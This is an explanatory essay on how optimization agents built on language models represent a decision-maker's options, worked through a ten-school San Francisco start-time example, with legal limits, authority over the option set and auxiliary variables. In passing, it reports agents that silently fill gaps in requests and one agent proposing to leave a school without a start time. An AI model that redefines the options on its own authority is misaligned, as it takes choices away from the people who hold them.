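# Decision spaces and the models an optimization agent builds: keeping the decision-maker's choice well defined

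## The two sets: what a person chooses among and what an agent's model contains

In mathematical optimization, someone describes the options for a decision in mathematical form and an algorithm searches them for the best one. Companies and public bodies use it to assign couriers to orders, schedule hospital staff and plan factories. Traditionally, a specialist talks to the manager or official who has the problem, writes the mathematics, brings back a proposal and starts again if the proposal misses something. Large language models can now do much of this in conversation. An optimization agent is a language model that builds and edits an optimization model, runs it and discusses the results with a decision-maker, the person or body whose choice the agent supports.

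The decision-maker chooses among real courses of action, such as timetables or delivery plans. The agent's model describes a second set, whose members are lists of numbers, and the agent may rewrite the model several times during the conversation. Sometimes the second set corresponds exactly to the real options, but it can also omit some of them or include plans that nobody could carry out.

### The parts of an optimization model

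AMPL's *Mathematical Optimization*, an introductory textbook chapter, divides an optimization model into decision variables, constraints and an objective function. Decision variables represent what somebody can choose, such as whether to open a warehouse or what price to charge. Constraints are conditions those variables must satisfy, such as staying within the budget or meeting all the demand. The objective function turns each combination of values into a single number, such as total cost, and the aim is to minimize or maximize that number. The feasible region is the set of all combinations that satisfy the constraints.

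A solver is software that takes a model and searches its feasible region for the best point. The modeler has to state what counts as an answer, but not how to find one, and can often swap one solver for another. JuMP, a modeling language built on the programming language Julia, passes models to a range of open-source and commercial solvers through a common interface.

Krupke (2026), in *Declarative Modeling with CP-SAT*, gives a compact example. Each item $i$ in a collection has a weight $w_i$ and a value $c_i$, and a knapsack can carry a total weight of $C$. Let $x_i$ be 1 if item $i$ goes in and 0 if it stays behind. The whole model is then

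$$\max \sum_i c_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_i \le C, \quad x_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

The same problem can take many mathematically equivalent forms, and the form greatly affects how long a solver takes. Krupke writes that a naive encoding may run out of time with fifty variables, while a better one finishes in two seconds with five thousand. So people who build models rewrite them constantly, and so do optimization agents.

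### Ten schools in San Francisco

San Francisco's school district changed the start times of all 133 of its schools in 2021. A 2019 California law had barred middle grades from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. Before the pandemic, the district's schools had opened at as many as 18 different times, according to UVA Darden, the business school of one of the researchers involved. Start times also affect the cost of busing, because a district needs more buses when many students start at once. Boston had tried an optimized schedule a few years earlier, but parents and city councilors objected, and the district shelved the plan two weeks after the school committee unanimously approved it.

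With Boston in mind, Arthur Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin gave San Francisco's officials a spreadsheet tool instead of a single answer. Officials ticked the conditions they wanted, and the tool generated matching schedules. District leaders explored thousands of near-optimal schedules this way, according to the INFORMS press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). The district chose three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. The researchers' study, *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, puts the transport saving at more than $5 million a year.

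Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, replace the spreadsheet with an optimization agent. They reduce the problem to ten schools with 5,857 students, which is small enough to run thousands of test conversations. The ten schools currently start at six different times, and each must move to one of the three standard times. The table lists the schools and the default schedule that the agent presents at the start of a conversation.

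| School | Students | Current start | Default schedule | Change (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir (pre-kindergarten) | 242 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 0 |
| Ortega (pre-kindergarten) | 399 | 9:20 | 9:30 | 10 |
| McCoppin (pre-kindergarten) | 225 | 9:20 | 9:30 | 10 |
| Transition Training Center (high school) | 5 | 8:00 | 7:50 | 10 |
| Balboa (high school) | 1,226 | 8:15 | 8:40 | 25 |
| Galileo (high school) | 1,851 | 8:00 | 7:50 | 10 |
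| Everett (middle school) | 709 | 8:00 | 7:50 | 10 |
| Lick (middle school) | 466 | 8:30 | 8:40 | 10 |
| Cobb (elementary) | 136 | 8:40 | 8:40 | 0 |
| Lawton (kindergarten to grade 8) | 598 | 9:30 | 9:30 | 0 |
| Total | 5,857 | | | 85 |

The student numbers count only those who rely on the district's transport, which is why the Transition Training Center has five.

### The decision space

Write $Q$ for the set of ten schools and $T$ for the set of three start times. The variable $x_{q,t}$ equals 1 if school $q$ starts at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. The decision space, which Drossman and colleagues call $S$, is

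$$S = \Big\{ x : x_{q,t} \in \{0,1\}, \ \sum_{t \in T} x_{q,t} = 1 \ \text{ for every } q \in Q \Big\}.$$

Exactly one of each school's three variables is 1. Thirty variables that can each be 0 or 1 allow $2^{30}$ combinations, a little over a billion. Assigning each school exactly one time leaves $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ of them.

Each of those 59,049 members is a complete schedule for the district. "Everett starts at 8:40" is a property that a third of the members share, not itself a member of $S$. The only condition in the definition is that each school has one start time. The definition doesn't take account of anyone's preferences or the California law, so $S$ includes the default schedule, in which Galileo, a high school, starts at 7:50.

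Two features of a schedule matter throughout the example. The peak load of a schedule $s$ is the largest number of students who start at the same time. With $e_q$ for the number of students at school $q$, it is

$$\ell(s) = \max_{t \in T} \sum_{q \in Q} e_q \, x_{q,t}.$$

Peak load serves as a rough stand-in for transport cost. The average change in start time measures disruption to families and staff. If $h_t$ is the clock time of option $t$ and $o_q$ is the current start of school $q$, the average change is

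$$\frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \Big| \sum_{t \in T} h_t \, x_{q,t} - o_q \Big|.$$

In the default schedule, Galileo, Everett and the Transition Training Center start at 7:50, with 1,851 + 709 + 5 = 2,565 students. The 8:40 group has 1,828 students and the 9:30 group has 1,464, so the peak load is 2,565. The changes in the last column of the table add up to 85 minutes, an average of 8.5 minutes per school.

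No schedule in $S$ has a lower average change than the default, because the default already puts every school at a standard time as close as possible to its current one. Only Balboa is equally close to two standard times, 25 minutes from both 7:50 and 8:40, and moving it to 7:50 would raise the peak load to 3,791. The peak load, however, can fall substantially, to a minimum of 1,987. If Galileo shares its slot with any school other than the tiny Transition Training Center, that slot holds at least 1,851 + 136 = 1,987 students. Otherwise, the other two slots must hold at least 4,001 students between them, so one holds at least 2,001.

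One schedule that reaches the minimum has Galileo and Cobb at 8:40, Balboa, Everett and the Transition Training Center at 7:50, and the other five schools at 9:30. Its average change is 16.5 minutes, nearly double the default's. Somebody has to judge whether having 578 fewer students at the peak is worth the larger change, since that can't be calculated.

### What the agent does in conversation

Each agent in the study consists of a language model, a prompt and a set of functions that the language model uses to act on the optimization model. In the most structured design, four functions let the agent fix or forbid a start time for a school, change the weight on peak load or average change, put an upper limit on either, and remove a constraint it added earlier. The agent then calls the solver and reports the new schedule with its peak load and average change. Less structured designs let the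 agent write the optimization model as free-form code. The stakeholder responds, perhaps only with "that still feels high", and the agent has to turn the remark into another edit. This back-and-forth led to an optimal schedule far more often than a single exchange did.

Some agents have less latitude. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a system that converts a user's remarks into settings for combining several objectives into one, such as how much weight courier cost should carry against punctuality. Ceyhan tested it on past courier assignments at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. Users cannot add constraints or alter the definition of the problem, so the feasible set stays the same for the whole session, and a user cannot impose a request about one particular courier or order. The San Francisco agents can impose such requests, so the structure of their models changes as people talk.

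### What a schedule is worth to the decision-maker

A utility function $U$ assigns each decision in $S$ a number for how much the decision-maker values it. Drossman and colleagues allow $U$ to take any form. They do not assume that people could write theirs down, since people often find out what they will accept only when they see a concrete proposal.

For their tests they needed a $U$ they could calculate, so they used simulated decision-makers: language models that each play a stakeholder with a hidden utility function. One plays a parent at Ortega who wants an early start. A schedule earns 0.252 if Ortega starts at 7:50, 0.126 at 8:40 and nothing at 9:30. It earns 0.416 if the average change is at most 11.5 minutes and 0.332 if the peak load is at most 2,500. In the published conversation the agent's proposals included these four schedules:

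| Schedule | Ortega starts | Average change (minutes) | Peak load | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 9:30 | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| Ortega fixed at 7:50 | 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| Ortega fixed at 8:40 | 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| The one the parent accepted | 9:30 | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The simulated parent first asked for an earlier start and ended up content with the latest one. The parent did not settle for too little, because 0.748 is the maximum over $S$. Putting Ortega at 7:50 makes the average change at least 16.5 minutes, even if every other school stays as close as it can to its current time, so the 0.416 is out of reach. Putting it at 8:40 uses all of the 11.5 minutes allowed, so every other school has to stay at a nearest standard time, and the peak cannot fall below 2,565. A schedule can meet both district-wide limits only with Ortega at 9:30.

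This $U$ also differs from the objective in the agent's model. The solver minimizes a weighted sum that every minute of change affects, while the parent's utility is constant between 12 and 30 minutes.

### The model changes and the decision space does not

Drossman and colleagues explicitly distinguish $S$, the set of decisions that the decision-maker cares about, from the feasible region of any optimization model used along the way. The agent may introduce auxiliary variables (which help with calculation or solving but are not part of the decision), add constraints that express what the person seems to want, or reformulate the model to make it easier to solve. Through all these changes, they write, "the decision-maker's choice always lies in" $S$.

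In the Ortega conversation, the agent fixed Ortega at 7:50, which cut the schedules its model allowed to $3^9 = 19{,}683$. The parent still had 59,049 to choose from, and eventually accepted one with Ortega at 9:30, which the agent's model had excluded at that earlier point.

The word "always" in that statement is a stipulation, because the paper defines the outcome of a conversation as a member of $S$. The experiment enforces this: the function that scores a schedule takes one of the three standard times for each named school, and the simulated parent is prompted to express confusion in response to any other time. A real parent's conversation with a general-purpose chatbot has no such restrictions unless someone builds them in.

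Krupke recommends a similar separation to anyone who writes models. Alongside the model, the programmer writes a verifier, a short piece of ordinary code that checks whether a candidate solution is valid and scores its quality, independently of any solver. For the schools, the validity check would test membership in $S$, and the quality score would be $U$, which nobody can write out beforehand in a real conversation.

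A decision-maker's choice is well defined when the options are fixed and each has one value to the decision-maker. The Ortega parent's options are 59,049 schedules, each with one value $U(s)$, and these stay the same however often the agent rewrites its model.

The set of options can be unsettled before any model exists. *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a request formulation-complete when every plausible way of filling in the missing facts leads to the same structure of variables, constraints and objective. This test covers more than the decision space, since a missing fact may affect only how the options rank, but some of the paper's examples concern the options themselves. In one, a user asks for courier routes without saying whether the courier has to return to the starting point. An agent that assumes a return trip without asking changes which routes are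 compared. Ge and colleagues found that strong agents often fill gaps of this kind silently.

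## What belongs in the decision space, and who may change it

Theories of choice usually start from a list of options that somebody has already made. *Options as mentalia* (2026), an abstract for a philosophy conference, notes that philosophers have written little about where the list comes from. In *What is a Decision Problem? Designing Alternatives*, Colorni and Tsoukiàs say that operations research has the same gap. Papers in the field tend to open with "given a set A of alternatives", although researchers know that the set is never given. People build it while they work on the problem, usually more than once. Drossman and colleagues built the set for the ten San Francisco schools.

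### What counts as an option

The members of a decision space have to meet four conditions:

- They exclude one another. A district that carries out one schedule can't carry out another in the same year.
- Together they cover everything the decision-maker can do about the question at hand.
- Each is complete enough to carry out. A start time for a single school isn't an option by itself.
- Each is within the decision-maker's power.

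The philosopher David Lewis defined an agent's options in 1981, in a passage that Schwarz quotes in *What are our options? (again)*. Lewis's options form a partition, meaning a set of ways of acting of which exactly one comes true. The agent can make any of them true at will, but can't make anything more specific true at will.

Read strictly, that last clause would divide $S$ much more finely. A school district controls bus routes and lunch breaks as well as start times, so a single schedule covers many ways of running the schools. Portmore points out in *What Are Our Options?* that which option counts as best can depend on how broadly one draws the options. Starting Galileo at 8:40 might work very well with one set of bus routes and fail with another.

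The wording of Drossman and colleagues suggests how much to include in the decision space. They first describe $S$ as all the feasible decisions available to the decision-maker, and later as the decisions that person "cares about". These differ, since a district could presumably start Cobb at 8:43, which nobody cares about, while a parent may care a great deal about a start time that isn't available. The two descriptions are compatible if what people care about determines which details distinguish one decision from another, and feasibility determines which combinations of those details are in the set. Similarly, Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, want a description of the options "which matters" to the client, but don't ask for a complete one.

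Preferences do not affect $S$, so "cares about" is not a reason to leave out schedules the person will probably dislike.

Whether a set covers everything depends on the question. Seven of the ten schools currently start at times outside the three standard ones, so $S$ does not include the district's present schedule. Keeping that schedule would mean no change for anyone and a peak load of 2,565, the same as the default's, so it beats the default on those two measures. The peak load makes the present schedule look better than it is, however, because Galileo at 8:00 and Balboa at 8:15 count as separate slots even though one bus could hardly serve both. $S$ contains every answer to the question of which standard time each school should get, but the exercise treats the decision to have standard times as already settled.

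Philosophers have had the most trouble with the condition about power. In *Options and the subjective ought*, Hedden (2012) imagines a hiker, Jane, at a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can in fact ford it, and fording has a higher expected utility than looking for an easier crossing or turning back. But she seriously doubts that she can, and Hedden concludes that she ought not to try. He solves the problem by treating her options as the decisions she is able to make, and requiring that they depend only on her beliefs and desires.

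That requirement makes sense for judging whether one person is rational. It doesn't suit $S$, because a parent, a principal, an official and an optimization agent must all refer to the same set. If the parent wrongly believes that the district offers a 9:20 start, 9:20 is still not in $S$.

### Options and outcomes

Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), defined an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. Luce and Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) presents this as a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state and the outcomes in the cells. The decision-maker picks the row, and the true state of the world determines which cell in that row is the outcome. Colorni and Tsoukiàs likewise separate a "variables space", which holds the options, from a "values space", which holds their consequences. In their example,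 someone choosing among lottery tickets can pick a ticket but not a prize.

The separation matters even in the school example, which has no uncertainty because each schedule has one peak load and one average change. Moving only Ortega from 9:30 to 8:40 in the default schedule gives an average change of 11.5 minutes and a peak load of 2,565. Moving only McCoppin gives the same figures, but an Ortega parent would regard it as a different decision.

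Conversely, people can ask for outcomes that no option produces. "Get the peak below 1,900" is a clear request, but the lowest peak load in $S$ is 1,987. An agent can treat the request as a target and report that no schedule meets it, but it can't add "a peak of 1,900" to the options.

### Hard limits and preferences

A schedule belongs in $S$ if the decision-maker could put it into effect once they chose it, however bad an idea it is. This test distinguishes hard limits from preferences.

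"Could" has to include legal authority here. San Francisco could physically open Galileo at 7:50, but California's start-time law, *CA SB328*, forbids it. Five of the ten schools are high or middle schools, and the law leaves each of them two of the three standard times. That cuts the number of schedules from 59,049 to $2^5 \times 3^5 = 7{,}776$.

Among the remaining schedules, the lowest possible average change rises from 8.5 minutes to 17.5. The lowest possible peak load rises to 2,317, because 4,257 high and middle school students now have to share two slots, and the most even split is 2,317 and 1,940. The default schedule and the other three listed earlier from the Ortega parent's conversation are all illegal. Including illegal schedules does no harm in a test of conversational skill, where every agent faces the same rules, but a real district that used this $S$ would get recommendations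 it couldn't adopt.

Even a legal limit needs interpreting. Lawton runs from kindergarten to grade 8, and if the rule for middle schools covers it, the number of lawful schedules falls to 5,184. The law also exempts rural schools without defining them, as the California School Boards Association (2024) notes. The missing definition doesn't matter in San Francisco, but it would matter to an agent helping a small inland district. In both cases the agent should ask the district which reading it has adopted, because an agent that chose the reading itself would be deciding what the options are.

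The algebraic form of a constraint doesn't show which kind it is. The condition $x_{\text{Everett},\,7:50} = 0$ could express the state law, a school board policy or the principal's dislike of early mornings. The law or the policy would belong in the definition of $S$, but the principal's dislike would be a preference constraint, which the agent may add to its model and remove again. So an agent needs to record who imposed each constraint and on what authority, alongside the constraint.

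Some constraints express a value that somebody has decided not to trade away. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, call these "values-driven constraints" and give fairness as a common example. Suppose San Francisco's board resolved that no preschooler should start before 8:00. The district could repeal the resolution and choose a 7:50 start, but while the resolution stands, an official drawing up the timetable has no authority to ignore it. Whether the rule is a hard limit therefore depends on who is deciding. It is one for the official, but for the board it is a preference that the board has chosen to make binding.

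Union rules are harder to place. In one sample conversation from Drossman and colleagues, the agent asks Everett's principal about constraints such as "union rules, afterschool programs, city regulations", as if they were all alike. If the principal mentions a union rule, the agent should ask what would happen to a schedule that broke it. A clause in a contract in force binds the district until the contract expires or both sides amend it, while a letter saying that teachers dislike 7:50 is evidence of their preferences. California's legislators treated contracts as binding in this sense in a 2018 draft of the start-time law, *SB 328* (2017), which made each district's compliance deadline depend on its collective bargaining agreement.

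People often present preferences as requirements, and the difference becomes clear only when they can't have everything. *Optimization Meets Participation* (Jeloudar, Lo and Mentzer, 2025) describes drawing school zones in San Francisco, where imposing all the ideal constraints often left no feasible map. The researchers used interactive tools to help people identify which constraints to relax. This is a good way to discover that a constraint was a preference, but it can't show that a legal requirement is optional, even if everyone involved is willing to drop it.

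### The 9:20 start and the principal's say

In their first message, the Ortega parent complained that the new schedule had moved the school from 9:20 to 9:30. They asked for a time closer to the current one or, ideally, an earlier one. The agent answered that the standard times didn't include 9:20 and offered 7:50 or 8:40 instead.

That was a good answer, because the agent neither added 9:20 to its model nor quietly treated 9:30 as close enough. But the request was reasonable. Moving only Ortega from 9:30 to 9:20 in the schedule the parent eventually accepted would reduce the average change from 11.5 minutes to 10.5 and leave the peak load at 2,453. The parent's utility table has no entry for 9:20, so the new schedule can't be scored, but a parent who wants an earlier start would presumably prefer it. The accepted schedule was the best in $S$, though one outside $S$ may have been better.

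Adding 9:20 for Ortega alone would enlarge $S$ from 59,049 schedules to 78,732. Adding it for every school would enlarge $S$ to $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$. Either change would undo part of the standardization, and the model would understate the cost by treating 9:20 and 9:30 as separate slots. The district should judge whether either change is worth making. The agent could have replied to the parent by saying who sets the list of times and offering to pass the request on.

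Drossman and colleagues count principals, parents, administrators and transportation coordinators as possible decision-makers. But a principal can't put a district-wide schedule into effect at will, so strictly the principal's options are acts such as endorsing a schedule, objecting to one or staying silent.

This makes little difference to the mathematics, since each schedule corresponds to one possible endorsement, but it matters a lot for what happens next. The study has 109 utility functions, each built to favor a particular schedule, and each simulated stakeholder looks for the best schedule for the whole district. Real stakeholders who did this would end up with many different favorites, and the district can carry out only one. A conversation with a principal therefore produces advice to the district and gives the principal no authority over $S$. In another of the study's conversations,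 an agent suggested leaving a school without a start time and Everett's principal agreed, but no principal could authorize that.

Laufer and colleagues argue that modelers routinely skip over such questions. When modelers define a decision variable, they assume that some decision-maker has certain options, which avoids "thorny questions about who is in control and whether they ought to be". In their example, a model may represent a regulatory fine as a single dollar amount to choose, when in practice the fine results from a long bureaucratic and deliberative process.

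### Changing the set

One objection to guarding $S$ this carefully is that the options in it are often poor, and a helper that treats the set as fixed will just guide people to the best of them. Colorni and Tsoukiàs make this complaint about their own field. They credit the main alternative to Ralph Keeney, who proposed "value-focused thinking" in 1992, in which people begin with what they value and derive the options from that.

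In their example, a couple wants a one-week holiday to celebrate ten years together, but every package is either attractive and expensive or cheap and dull. The couple could consider two-week packages or, since the point was to celebrate, buy ten concert tickets instead. In another example, a student may have to fly to a conference but won't know for three months. She can buy a cheap ticket now and risk wasting it, or wait and risk a much higher price. A third option is to pay the airline a fee to hold today's price.

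In *What is a decision?*, Powell (2026) similarly worries that modelers who begin with some variable $x$ have skipped finding out what anybody could change. When touring an Amazon fulfillment facility, he looked for anything that could be different, since each such thing was the result of a decision.

Colorni and Tsoukiàs also work through a case in optimization. A client wants shops to cover a city, where a shop covers its own district and the adjacent ones. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the client opens a shop in district $j$, and let $D$ be the matrix that records which districts cover which. The first model finds the smallest number of shops that covers everything:

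$$\min \sum_j x_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dx \ge 1, \quad x_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

The answer turns out to be more shops than the client can afford. So the analyst goes back and writes a second model, in which $y_j$ is 1 if district $j$ is covered, $w_j$ is the importance of the district, $c_j$ is the cost of a shop there and $C$ is the budget:

$$\max \sum_j w_j y_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad Dx \ge y, \quad \sum_j c_j x_j \le C, \quad x_j, y_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

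The client is still choosing where to open shops, but the set of plans now includes those that leave some districts uncovered and excludes those that exceed the budget. Full coverage was a preference that the client had stated as a requirement, and the budget was a hard limit that nobody had mentioned. An agent that refused to reconsider $S$ could not have progressed beyond the first model.

The objection is right that $S$ has to be able to change, but that doesn't mean the agent should be the one to change it. In the procedure that Colorni and Tsoukiàs describe, each step produces a new set from the current one, with the option of going back and starting a new branch. The procedure ends when the client declares the current version satisfactory. The analyst does much of the inventing, but the client decides whether to accept it.

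The same division of labor works for an optimization agent. It should propose new options freely, but an option enters $S$ only when somebody with authority over the relevant limit explicitly accepts it, and leaves $S$ in the same way. For the couple planning a celebration, "good idea, let's look at concerts" is enough. For the schools, the legislature can change the earliest legal start time. State law already required each district's governing board to set the length of the school day, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the start-time bill. The agent and the Ortega parent can't change either limit.

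Asking for authorization adds little delay when the person in the conversation can give it, since the agent needs only a sentence to ask. It takes longer when someone else has the authority, but an unauthorized option would probably fail later anyway.

After an amendment, somebody has to redo the earlier comparisons. Suppose the district noticed the state law only after the Ortega parent's conversation had ended. No lawful schedule has an average change below 17.5 minutes, so the parent can no longer get the 0.416 attached to a change of at most 11.5 minutes. The best available utility is now $0.252 + 0.332 = 0.584$, and it requires Ortega to start at 7:50. One such schedule puts Ortega, Muir, McCoppin and Cobb at 7:50, Galileo and Lawton at 9:30, and the other four schools at 8:40, with a peak load of 2,449. A real parent might object to its average change of 53.5 minutes, but this utility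 function assigns the same value to every average change above the threshold. The amendment moves Ortega from the latest slot to the earliest in the parent's best schedule.

An amendment doesn't require the agent to redo everything. If the value of a schedule doesn't depend on what else is on offer, comparisons between two schedules that remain in $S$ still hold. If an amendment only removes options, the old best schedule is still the best as long as it remains in $S$. If it only adds options, the agent has to compare the old best with the new ones and recheck anything it said was impossible, since a new schedule may make it possible. Scores also change, because Drossman and colleagues divide a result's utility by the maximum over $S$. A lawful schedule worth 0.584 to the Ortega parent scores 0.78 before the amendment and 1 after it.

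### Boston and San Francisco

In December 2017, Boston's school committee approved a new schedule of school start times, which the district then shelved. The schedule would have been the city's first change of start times in 30 years and would have affected 85% of schools, according to Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019). Start times at some elementary schools would have shifted by up to two hours, and children as young as four could have started at 7:15. In a statement that the Boston Teachers Union published, parents and students said they were "appalled at the lack of transparency" and objected that officials had relied on an algorithm from MIT.

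Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019), in *From School Buses to Start Times*, designed their algorithm to reconcile transport costs with competing objectives. Martin told Education Week (2019) that start times also concern parents' lives, teenagers' health and equity. But the public saw only one finished schedule.

Boston also complicates the condition about power. The committee had the formal authority to adopt the schedule, but the schedule never took effect. Powell lists several meanings of "decision", including a choice from a set and a commitment to carry something out. Boston's committee made the choice, but the district couldn't sustain the commitment. Like Jane at the creek, the committee could choose an option even though it was unclear whether that option could be carried out. A definition of $S$ based only on legal authority would not have accounted for this.

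UVA Darden reports that San Francisco's researchers used a much simpler approximation of transport costs, which let them produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston. Officials could therefore try out conditions themselves. A talk abstract for *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes the earlier difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem in which policymakers understood the objectives and constraints but couldn't solve the optimization, while researchers could solve it but didn't know enough about the policy. The final schedule aligned the end of the day at many nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

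Officials who ticked a box were usually testing a preference. The schedules it excluded stayed in the decision space, so officials could get them back by unticking it. This kept the choice with the people who had the authority to make it, and let them learn what they would have to give up for each condition before they insisted on it.

The tool may not account for the whole difference. San Francisco wasn't in compliance with the new state law and had a legal deadline to change start times at many of its schools, while Boston's district could abandon the new plan and keep its old schedule. San Francisco's schools were also teaching remotely when the planning began, which gave the district what Delarue called a clean slate. With only two cities and this many differences, nobody can separate the effect of the interactive process from the effect of having no easy way to keep the old schedule.

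A majority of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of the changes, according to INFORMS. A research poster, *Surprise?* (2023), reports that families' average satisfaction was 3.26 out of 5. Group averages ranged from 2.90 for American Indian or Alaskan Native families to 3.68 for Pacific Islander families.

Those families gave their opinions about a year after the change, while officials could test conditions beforehand. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes this as a general pattern: insiders often set the objectives and constraints, and the effects on outsiders don't appear in the model. Requiring authority to amend $S$ doesn't correct that, and it could make things worse if agents used it as a reason to turn people away. If parents ask for 9:20 but can't add it to the list, the people with that authority should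 hear how many asked.

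## Auxiliary variables: how a larger model represents the same decisions

Once someone has decided what belongs in $S$, the agent must describe it in a form that a solver accepts. Integer linear programming solvers work mainly with weighted sums of variables, but peak load is a maximum and the change in a start time is an absolute value. The agent therefore adds auxiliary variables for such quantities and constraints that link them to the decision. Each point in the model's feasible region then contains more numbers than a schedule does.

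### Projection and extensions

Write $x$ for a decision and $w$ for the values of all the auxiliary variables together. The model's feasible region $F$ is then a set of pairs $(x, w)$. Its projection is what remains after dropping $w$ from every pair:

$$\text{proj}(F) = \{\, x : (x, w) \in F \ \text{for at least one } w \,\}.$$

The model represents the decision space exactly if $\text{proj}(F) = S$. Any pair in $F$ that contains a given decision is an extension of that decision. A decision can have one extension, several or infinitely many.

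Guns, Bleukx and colleagues (2026), in *Translating finite-domain integer constraint models*, give a working version of this condition. Their software, CPMpy, is a Python library that takes a model in high-level terms and rewrites it for whichever type of solver the user picks. A rewritten model counts as a "constraint reformulation" if it keeps the original variables, perhaps adds some, and has the same solutions as the original model when one looks only at the original variables. This has two halves:

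- Every solution of the rewritten model projects onto a solution of the original, so the solver can't return something that isn't a decision.
- Every solution of the original has at least one extension, so the rewriting hasn't lost any decisions.

Their example is the constraint $\min(x, y, z) \le 10$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are whole numbers. The rewritten version adds a variable $m$ and splits the constraint in two: $\min(x, y, z) = m$ and $m \le 10$. The triple (12, 7, 30) satisfies the original, and its only extension has $m = 7$. The triple (12, 15, 30) doesn't satisfy the original and has no extension, because $m$ would have to be 12. In this example the triple determines $m$, but the definition doesn't require the original variables to determine the added ones.

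Real translations add far more than one variable. Guns and colleagues ran 250 optimization problems from a 2024 solver competition through their library. By the last step, which leaves only true-or-false variables, the average model had 33 times as many constraints as at the start and 85 times as many true-or-false variables. The original whole-number variables had disappeared. The library records how to calculate each one and computes their values after the solver finishes, so the user still gets an answer in the original terms.

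The 30 binary variables in the school example are an encoding of this sort, since one variable per school with three possible values would carry the same information. Two binary variables per school would also work, but they have four combinations, so the model would need a constraint to exclude the fourth. Without that constraint, the model would allow $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ schedules instead of 59,049.

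### The school model in full

With the notation from the earlier definitions, the model that the most structured agent starts from is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min \quad & \alpha\, \ell + \beta\, \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} c_q \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{t \in T} x_{q,t} = 1 && \text{for every school } q \\
& c_q \ge \sum_{t \in T} h_t\, x_{q,t} - o_q && \text{for every school } q \\
& c_q \ge o_q - \sum_{t \in T} h_t\, x_{q,t} && \text{for every school } q \\
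& \ell \ge \sum_{q \in Q} e_q\, x_{q,t} && \text{for every start time } t \\
& x_{q,t} \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The model has 41 variables: the 30 binaries, ten change variables $c_q$ and one peak variable $\ell$. The nonnegative weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the peak and the average change count. The agent's version measures the peak in hundreds of students, so the default schedule's peak of 25.65 is on a similar scale to its average change of 8.5 minutes. Drossman and colleagues also give a fuller objective with a separate preference for every school and time, but they left those 30 preferences out of the agent's tools because they would be hard to tune.

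The first constraint gives each school exactly one start time. The next two make $c_q$ at least as large as the change at school $q$. If Ortega moves from 9:20 to 8:40, the new time minus the old one is −40 minutes. The two inequalities then require $c_q \ge -40$ and $c_q \ge 40$, so the smallest value allowed is 40, the size of the change.

The three constraints on $\ell$ work in a similar way. The largest group in the default schedule has 2,565 students, so $\ell$ must be at least 2,565. AMPL's *BIM production for worst case* explains that this captures a maximum because a number is at least as large as every item on a list exactly when it is at least as large as the biggest.

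This model's projection is $S$. The first and last lines define $S$, so any feasible point contains a member of $S$. Conversely, for any schedule in $S$, setting each $c_q$ to the true change and $\ell$ to the true peak satisfies the remaining constraints. Larger values also work, so every schedule has infinitely many extensions.

An upper limit on $\ell$ still removes the right schedules. If the agent adds $\ell \le 2{,}500$, a schedule keeps an extension exactly when its true peak is at most 2,500. But a lower limit such as $\ell \ge 3{,}000$ removes no schedules, because the model allows $\ell$ to rise to 3,000 for any schedule.

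### Why add variables at all

Suppose the district limits the total change across the ten schools to $B$ minutes. Write $d_q$ for the signed change at school $q$, negative if the school moves earlier. The limit is then

$$|d_1| + |d_2| + \dots + |d_{10}| \le B.$$

To express this limit without absolute values or extra variables, the model needs one inequality for each way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of every $d_q$, requiring the resulting sum to be at most $B$. Ten signs give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ inequalities, none of which is redundant if each $d_q$ can be any number. With the change variables, 20 inequalities relate the $c_q$ to the $d_q$, and one more, $\sum_q c_q \le B$, sets the limit.

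Mathematicians call the larger description an extended formulation. *Lifts of convex sets and cone factorizations* (2011) uses this shape as an example. For $n$ quantities, the extended formulation has $2n$ variables and $2n + 1$ constraints, and it replaces a set of inequalities whose number grows exponentially with $n$.

A shape in more dimensions can have fewer faces than its shadow has sides. For example, a solid with six faces can cast an eight-sided shadow, because edges of the solid become sides of the shadow. *Lifting for Simplicity* (2020) shows two different six-faced shapes that both project onto the same regular octagon, so the smallest extended formulation needn't be unique.

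The schools don't actually need the change variables. Each school gets exactly one of three times, so its change can take only three values, which the agent can calculate in advance:

$$\Big| \sum_{t \in T} h_t\, x_{q,t} - o_q \Big| = \sum_{t \in T} |h_t - o_q|\, x_{q,t}.$$

For Ortega, the right-hand side is the weighted sum $90\,x_{7:50} + 40\,x_{8:40} + 10\,x_{9:30}$. Substituting these sums into the model removes 10 variables and 20 constraints and turns the limit on total change into a single inequality. One of the code-writing agents in Drossman and colleagues' study wrote its model this way.

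The identity depends on the one-time rule. If an agent removed that rule and left McCoppin without a start time, the right-hand side would be 0, so dropping the school would count as no disruption. The left-hand side would count it as a disruption of 560 minutes, because 9:20 is 560 minutes after midnight.

The two versions also differ when a solver temporarily allows fractions, as most do at some stage of the search. If Balboa is assigned half to 7:50 and half to 8:40, the average is 8:15, its current time, so the version with $c_q$ allows a change of zero. The weighted sum gives 25 minutes, the same change as either real option. Both versions represent the same 59,049 schedules, but the weighted sum gives the solver better information about which ones are worth exploring.
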